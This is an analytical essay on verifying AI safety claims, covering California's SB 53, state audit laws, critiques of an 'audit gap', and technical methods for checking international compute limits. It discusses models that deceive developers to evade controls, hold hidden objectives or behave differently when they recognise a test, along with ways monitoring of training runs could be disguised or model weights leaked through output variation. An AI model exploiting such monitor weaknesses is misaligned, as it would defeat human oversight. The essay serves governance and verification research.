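Singer and colleagues say SB 53 empowers government bodies to verify companies' claims. ARI's description fits the law's text better, since SB 53 requires no audit and has no counterpart to the AI Office's power to evaluate a model. The two accounts are closer than they look, because Singer and colleagues also want California to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. They leave much to be settled in practice, including how detailed a framework must be. A company that promises "appropriate testing" can keep that promise more easily than one that promises ten named tests before each release.

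### States that require or prepare for audits

SB 53 has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois, and Illinois has added the audit that California dropped. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI* describes measures that three states enacted in 2026:

- **Illinois:** SB 315 requires frontier developers to have an independent audit every year. It also sets rules on the auditors' access and on keeping and publishing the results.
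- **California:** SB 813 asks a state agency to convene working groups that will set standards for auditors. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit.
- **Virginia:** HB 797 directs a state commission to study how to license auditors and recommend legislation, which could lead to a bill in early 2027.

California has only just begun to organise the writing of standards for AI audits, so the Transparency Coalition is premature in comparing the new auditors to accounting firms, which risk their reputations when they approve a company's books. The coalition is an advocacy group that advised on the Illinois bill and testified for the California ones. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) adds that experts still disagree about which risks matter most and how they might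 arise.

The Illinois law could still matter well beyond the state. Developers generally offer the same model everywhere, so regulators and customers in California and Europe will also be able to read whatever the law requires developers to publish about an audit.

### The audit gap

Seth and Sankarapu's audit gap is the shortfall between the access a legal claim presupposes and the access checkers have. They base it on a coding of 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks. For each one, they recorded what the text requires, what would have to be true of a model for the requirement to be meaningful, what evidence the authorities accept, and what access that evidence presupposes. They compared that access with the best that four evaluators (AISI, METR, Apollo Research and FAR.AI) could routinely get under voluntary agreements in 2024 and 2025. They rated an instrument green if the evaluators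 have enough access, amber if a secure-access agreement could close the gap, and red if the necessary access is not available at scale.

SB 53, SB 1047 and the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems were rated red, and sixteen other instruments were rated amber. Singapore's AI Verify, a set of tests and questions for AI products, was rated partly green because it mostly covers properties that can be observed in outputs, such as bias and robustness. A United Nations resolution received no colour rating.

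The colours do not consistently follow the rule. Seth and Sankarapu record the same access level, outputs and documents, for SB 53 and Article 55, yet they colour SB 53 red and Article 55 amber. Eight other instruments presuppose access only to outputs, which all four evaluators have, so they should be green under the rule, but all eight are amber. The colours seem to reflect whether the evidence could support the strongest claim that Seth and Sankarapu read into the text, rather than the level of access.

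Their reading of the texts is also open to challenge. They checked only four of the 21 instruments, including SB 53, against the primary text. Yet they write that SB 53 has no civil penalties, when it allows up to $1 million per violation. They also read it as requiring developers to claim that a model has no hidden objectives. The law requires a developer to describe how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model evades control. A developer can do this while admitting that it can't rule out hidden objectives.

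METR and Apollo Research are a poor choice of checkers for some instruments. They would not normally examine a CV sorter, for example. For biometric systems, the AI Act gives notified bodies access to the training data and, as a last resort, to the model's parameters. The AI Office can demand access that a voluntary evaluator has to negotiate. Some evaluators have also gained deeper access since 2025 by working inside Anthropic and OpenAI. A measure of the gap should take legal rights to access into account, although they do not guarantee that anyone has the skill to use them.

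Seth and Sankarapu tested their result by reclassifying five disputed instruments, and found that every instrument still had some claim that outsiders could not check. This test supports their conclusion less than it seems to, because an instrument has a gap if it contains even one uncheckable claim that something is absent. The conclusion therefore depends almost entirely on the argument that a test that finds no problem cannot rule out a hidden objective. That argument is strong, and it does not depend on the table.

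Assurance can be fragile even when everyone obeys the law. A developer could test its model, publish an honest summary and comply fully with SB 53, but the evidence would not support a customer who took compliance to mean that the model had no dangerous aims. Seth and Sankarapu sensibly propose that laws state what each kind of evidence can establish and treat claims about hidden objectives separately from claims about bias or capability.

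They also propose a pilot in which an outside verifier would reproduce evidence about a model's internals. For a claim such as "the model reliably refuses to help make biological weapons", the developer would supply three results:

- a probe that detects such requests from the model's activations
- an experiment showing which components the refusals depend on
- a comparison showing that this mechanism appeared during safety training

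The verifier would repeat the work in a secure computing environment and publish the result even if the attempt failed. This could make evidence about refusals much stronger. However, the pilot accepts only claims that a verifier can settle using a set of test cases, and nobody knows how to put "the model has no hidden objectives" in that form. The pilot would therefore not close the part of the gap that worries Seth and Sankarapu most.

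### What disclosure achieves without proof

Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that the gap may be partly deliberate. Regulators in other fields often require a company to document its risks, test its product and report accidents, but not to prove that the product is safe, because that can't be proved. These duties create records and make someone answerable for them.

Federal authorities penalised Cruise for incomplete and false crash reports without having to prove that its driverless cars were unsafe. SB 53 similarly prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable. A company may redact trade secrets from what it publishes, but it must keep the unredacted version for five years. If a model later causes a disaster, investigators can compare what the company knew with what it published, and injured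 people may be able to use any difference in court.

Records deter a company from breaking the rules only if it expects someone to look at them and the penalty to matter. A $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of yearly revenue for a company large enough to face SB 53's main duties. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a moderate-assurance audit might cost at least that much. A developer that had promised such an audit in its framework could therefore save money by skipping it and paying the fine for one violation, unless the damage to its reputation cost more.

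Disclosure can provide some evidence about a model's hidden aims. Under SB 53, developers must report when a model deceives them to get round their controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. They do not have to prove that a model would never do this. But they can report only the deception they notice, so developers that monitor their models less will have less to report.

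## Checking AI commitments between rival states

California can fine a developer that breaks its own safety framework, and the EU's AI Office can demand a developer's documents. Nobody has that kind of power over the United States or China, so if they signed an agreement on AI, each would have to check for itself whether the other was keeping it. Each would also expect some cheating and would refuse any access that might help its rival.

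In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (2026), Dong Ting, an associate professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that governments should first build ways to check AI commitments instead of waiting until they trust each other. Dong complains that American institutions set most of the current standards for products built by American companies, and that access to the strongest models depends more on political alliances than on safety records. Such evaluations look self-interested to Beijing, and Washington sees no value in an open safety pledge that outsiders cannot check.

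The complaint is somewhat overstated. Britain's AI Security Institute also tests American models, and Dong's own example is the institute's August report on unauthorised actions by agents running on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. But Chinese officials cannot repeat the institute's tests. Dong wants tests that third parties can replicate, tamper-evident records of what models do, and cryptographic proofs that reveal nothing about a model's weights. Dong also admits that models may behave differently when they recognise a test, and concludes that verification must be continuous and jointly designed.

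### A limit on training runs

The commitment that researchers have studied most is a limit on the computing used to train a model. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare every training run above a certain size in advance and let monitors follow it. A version that also requires tests might be:

*No developer continues a training run past 10²⁶ calculations until outside testers have examined the model as it stands at that point.*

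California's SB 53 begins to apply to AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Training a typical language model takes about six calculations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) of text. A checker who knew how many parameters a model uses for each token, and how many tokens it was trained on, could therefore estimate the total. A model that uses a trillion parameters for every token would reach 10²⁶ calculations after about 17 trillion tokens.

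A checker has to confirm that the declared runs were as large as their developers said and that the tests took place. The checker also has to confirm that nobody in the other country carried out an undeclared run, which is much harder.

### Finding the chips

An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second during training. At that speed, 10²⁶ calculations take 2.9 million chip-days, so an undeclared run of that size needs many chips.

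New chips are fairly easy to follow. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that one company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the memory they need, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could track each chip from the factory to a registered data centre.

Chips already in use are the bigger problem. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would leave about a million unaccounted for. Together these could finish the run in three days, although they would draw as much power as a large nuclear reactor. Smaller sites are easier to hide but slower:

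| Chips at the site (as H100s) | Power | What a satellite could see | Time to 10²⁶ calculations | Time to 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Cooling equipment on an industrial scale | 29 days | 7 hours |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling plant unusually large for the building | 9.5 months | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | 8 years | 29 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A shipping container with ordinary air conditioning | 79 years | 9.5 months |

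One program that searches satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test set and missed all four below that. A state can use satellites without its rival's permission, but it needs the cooperation of the rival's utilities to check electricity records. A steady load of 10 megawatts could also come from a cryptocurrency mine or a factory instead of a data centre.

These results are for sites that nobody was trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a state could conceal a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, which is enough to break the limit in one to ten months. A lower limit would be far harder to enforce. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would ban runs above 10²⁴ calculations, which a site with 1,000 chips could reach in a month. Developers are also learning to spread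 one run over several sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that this may make it unsafe to exempt small data centres from monitoring.

### Watching the power supply

The draft treaty would keep inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and sensors at registered data centres at all times. It compares this to the round-the-clock surveillance that the International Atomic Energy Agency increasingly uses at nuclear sites. The sensors would have to distinguish training a model from running one for customers.

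During AI training, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results, usually about once a second, so the data centre's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, wrote a program that follows this rhythm even when it drifts. In five-minute simulated recordings, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The program needs only a meter that takes two readings a second.

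The best of the eight disguises tested hid training in up to 73% of the recordings. Over a whole day, the detection program still caught at least 87% of runs disguised this way. The disguise also meant that the operator needed roughly two to four times as much computing for training. The main weakness is that all the power data came from a simulation, not a real data centre. Other equipment with a regular cycle can also cause false alarms.

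A sensor on each chip picks up more detail. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded 23.4 hours of current with a probe clamped to the power cable of a single Nvidia chip. A program trained to recognize permitted work flagged anything else. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden within permitted work, typically within three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, a site with 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would need a stricter rule or a way to combine the signals.

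The program depends on a calibration sample that contains only permitted work. Kimpson set the alarm threshold so that 5% of this half-hour sample exceeded it. When 90 seconds of training got into the sample, the threshold rose so far that the program missed one kind of hidden training completely. A simple test would not have revealed the fault, because the program still flagged training that the operator made no attempt to hide. Inspectors would have to control the chips while recording the sample.

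### Records that nobody can change later

A power meter cannot show which model is being trained or how many calculations have been run. The operator has records of both but could alter them. One protection is a hash, a short fingerprint of a file. Changing a single character in the file changes the hash, and finding another file with the same hash is practically impossible. If the operator hands over hashes of the records as the work proceeds, it can keep the records secret but cannot change them later without being caught.

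*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that would hash everything entering or leaving a data centre. Optical splitters give both sides a copy of the signal, so neither has to trust a chip that the other supplied. The checkers receive only the hashes. They later choose some at random, and the operator sends the matching data to a secure facility, which compares it with the declared work. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of including at least one false record, regardless of the total number of records.

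Nobody has built the device yet. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. They also found a serious weakness in their design. The same model can give slightly different answers to the same question, and an operator could hide data in the differences. In the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 chips could send out a stolen or undeclared one-terabyte model this way in under three days. Making the answers exactly repeatable would prevent most of this leakage, and some developers have begun to do so. The device would also miss data that left by another route, such as on a disk carried out by hand.

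Companies could start with ordinary logs of what each chip does, which Dean and Larsen (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* as a way to verify a slowdown in AI research. They consider their basic method too easy to cheat, but think extra auditing could keep the error to about 6%. A company that could misreport 6% of its million chips would have 60,000 for an undeclared run, enough to reach the limit in seven weeks.

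### Repeating part of the run

Checkers can confirm a declared run by repeating some of it. *SciCheck* (2026) explains why they can't simply train the model again and compare: two runs that start from different random numbers end with different weights, and both are valid. Short stretches are reproducible, apart from small rounding differences, if the checkers begin from the same saved version and use the same data. A check would work like this:

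1. During training, the operator saves the model at regular intervals and hands over a hash of each saved version and of the data used in between.
2. After the run, the checkers choose some intervals at random.
3. In a secure facility, they repeat the training in those intervals and compare the results with the next saved versions.

Suppose the run has 1,000 intervals and the operator lied about 50 of them. If the checkers repeat 59 intervals chosen at random, they have at least a 95% chance of finding a false one, using about 6% of the original computing. If the operator lied about only one interval, the chance falls to about 6%.

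The comparison has to allow for rounding differences between machines, which *Hawkeye* (2026) notes can build up during training. Checkers therefore need to use the same kind of chip or accept results that differ slightly, and accepting larger differences makes cheating easier to hide.

The first prototypes are under way. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the engineering firm Amodo, describes a pilot that combines network taps with repeated calculations on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs a test site where a government-funded red team controls the test plan and publishes both failures and successes. Because Amodo is building the pilot it describes, the red team's results will be better evidence than Amodo's own optimism.

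*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes repeating declared runs and also accounting for all the computing at a site, because repeating a declared run does not reveal an undeclared one. If the declared work fills nearly all the chips' time, little time is left for a secret run or for faking records.

### Enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that encrypts the data it works on and signs a statement of which software it loaded. It could show that a site is running an approved training program without revealing the data or the model. Nvidia already sells chips with this feature, and the slowdown is small. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) measured the slowdown on the H100, and *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured it on the newer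 B200. Asad and Grunseid work for a company in this business, and they tested training on only one machine with eight chips.

Enclaves suit rival states less well than companies. A Chinese inspector would have to trust the American manufacturers whose keys sign the statement. In 2025, researchers extracted secrets from enclaves by fitting a device between a computer and its memory. *TEE Anchor* (2026) points out that such attacks require physical access, which is hard to get in a guarded data centre. Under an arms-control agreement, however, the guards would work for the state under inspection, so they would not stop that state from getting access.

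A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead of a manufacturer. It convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing the secrets behind it, for example that a particular model produced a particular answer. Such proofs are possible because checking a calculation can take much less work than doing it. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying matrices. Suppose an operator says that A multiplied by B is C. The checker picks a random vector r and tests whether:

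*A(Br) = Cr*

For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, this test takes 3 × 10⁸ multiplications, while the usual way to calculate AB takes 10¹². With suitable arithmetic, a wrong C passes the test with probability at most 1/m, where m is the number of values each entry of r can take. Zero-knowledge systems use more elaborate tests of this kind, in which the checker sees only fingerprints of the secret matrices.

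The checker needs little computation, but the operator has to do a lot. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) compiles the amounts that developers of these systems report. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes an audit that needs less computation. It proves that a finished model performs as claimed on text the auditor chooses, but does not cover the training itself.

| Method | Task | Reported cost |
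|---|---|---|
| Enclave, H100 | Answering users | 4–8% slower |
| Enclave, B200 | Answering users | 1–3% slower, or 30–40% if badly configured |
| Enclave, eight B200s | Training | 10–13% slower |
| Zero-knowledge proof | One pass through a model with 13 billion parameters | Almost 15 minutes |
| Zero-knowledge proof | One fine-tuning step, 3–13 billion parameters | 2–4 minutes, about 1,000 times as long as the step |
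| Zero-knowledge audit | 512 tokens, 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds |

If proving a computation takes a thousand times as much work as running it, proving every step of a month-long run on the same chips would take more than 80 years. Proofs about a model's answers are improving faster. *DiFR* (2025) cites an estimate of 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion parameters, plus 23 days to prepare the fingerprints. That estimate assumes a separate proof for each token. Xia and colleagues describe newer systems that prove a whole answer at once, at 86 to 174 tokens a minute, though for much smaller models.

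*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that checks random paths through the model, which reduces the work to milliseconds but discloses some of the weights. A state that wanted to keep its best model secret might object to repeated checks of this kind.

For the sample commitment, a proof could establish that the developer later used the same model the testers examined, but not that the tests were good enough. As Seth and Sankarapu observe, most methods for verifying AI agreements concern the infrastructure around a model, not what happens inside it. A model that recognised that it was being tested could pass the tests even if the agreement were perfectly verified.

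Researchers disagree about how soon such checks could be ready. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 mechanisms and finds that those a treaty needs most, such as meters built into chips, are the least mature. The meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to come into wide use. Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* concludes that, with a serious effort, states could verify rules for data centres within a few years. Both may be right, because some methods add sensors around existing chips.

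### What nuclear inspectors could see

Underground nuclear explosions send seismic waves across borders, so the United States and the Soviet Union could monitor each other from a distance. But instruments could not always distinguish a test from an earthquake. According to Daley, Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year in early 1963, and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to accept, rather than findings from seismology. The two sides failed to agree on a complete ban, and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

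Later agreements let inspectors onto military bases. Under the New START treaty of 2010, American and Russian inspectors could make up to 18 visits a year and count the warheads on a chosen missile. Such counts are useful because a warhead is a physical object containing rare material, and a state cannot quickly produce another.

A trained model is a file, and a copy works as well as the original. Sending one terabyte over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 13 minutes. Inspectors who watched an operator delete one copy would not know whether others existed. Daley therefore argues that monitors have to detect a forbidden training run before it ends, because a later discovery would come too late to serve as a warning.

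Training a large model is more like a nuclear test than a warhead, since it happens at particular sites, takes weeks and uses a lot of power. But nuclear tests have few peaceful uses, whereas one data centre may serve customers, scientists and the army. Daley compares a data centre to a fermenter, which can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. The limit on training also becomes less effective as training becomes more efficient, because a permitted run can then produce a model as capable as those the limit was meant to control. Some models also become more capable by using more computing to answer each question.

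### Whether checking is worth the risk

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) predict in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* that China would cheat on an agreement while American courts held American companies to it. They also say inspectors would have nothing to count, because the same model can draft both a legal brief and a phishing campaign.

That is a strong objection to an agreement about how states use their models, but a weaker one to a limit on training, because chips and electricity can be measured. Dodge and Hochberg say neither is open to inspection, but the experiments with power sensors suggest otherwise, at least at sites that inspectors know about. The expectation of cheating is also a reason to verify. Dong says the designers of arms-control agreements assumed states might try to evade them.

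Their political argument is harder to answer. A country that expects a short lead in AI to become permanent has little reason to accept a limit, however good the monitoring is. Daley accepts this and considers only cases where each government would rather have early warning than take the other by surprise.

Better monitoring can make agreement harder. Records that reveal a forbidden run may also show how quickly a state can bring its computing together and which sites do military work. If the state restricts access to protect these secrets, the other side doubts its compliance more and asks for more access. Daley suggests that each side measure in advance what a monitoring system would reveal beyond compliance, and that experts trusted by both sides test claims about evasion. These steps would make it harder for opponents to treat every imaginable trick as proof that checking is hopeless,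 though they would not settle how much doubt is acceptable.

### Where diplomacy stands

Current international proposals are much less specific than the sample commitment. Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on 23 November for a global framework on AI risks with independent oversight. Guterres set a deadline for the framework, but governments still have to decide what it would require and who would check it.

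Six countries and ten companies, but not the United States or China, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings of serious incidents. The call has no deadlines or common risk limits against which to check whether they comply.

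Britain wants to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact". In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office says the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes both the United States and China, which gives the proposal a wider reach than the Paris Call. For states to verify the commitment to independent checks, the compact would need to specify at least which models it covers, what access checkers get and when they must report.

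Direct talks between the two powers may produce something more limited than a single treaty. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* expects a process of at least one to two years that leads to several channels between experts, diplomats and security officials. It notes that China still has no body with clear authority to evaluate the risks of frontier AI.

Few people work on the technical side of verification. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* (Cankaya) describes a workshop of about 40 people in Berkeley who found almost no researchers in mainland China working on how to verify an AI treaty. Since then, American, Chinese and European researchers have published a joint paper, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026), on how the two countries could turn shared aims into claims that each can check.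 It calls for research on methods that both sides would trust. A similar group of scientists spent two decades developing verification methods for nuclear tests, which later became part of the comprehensive test-ban treaty.
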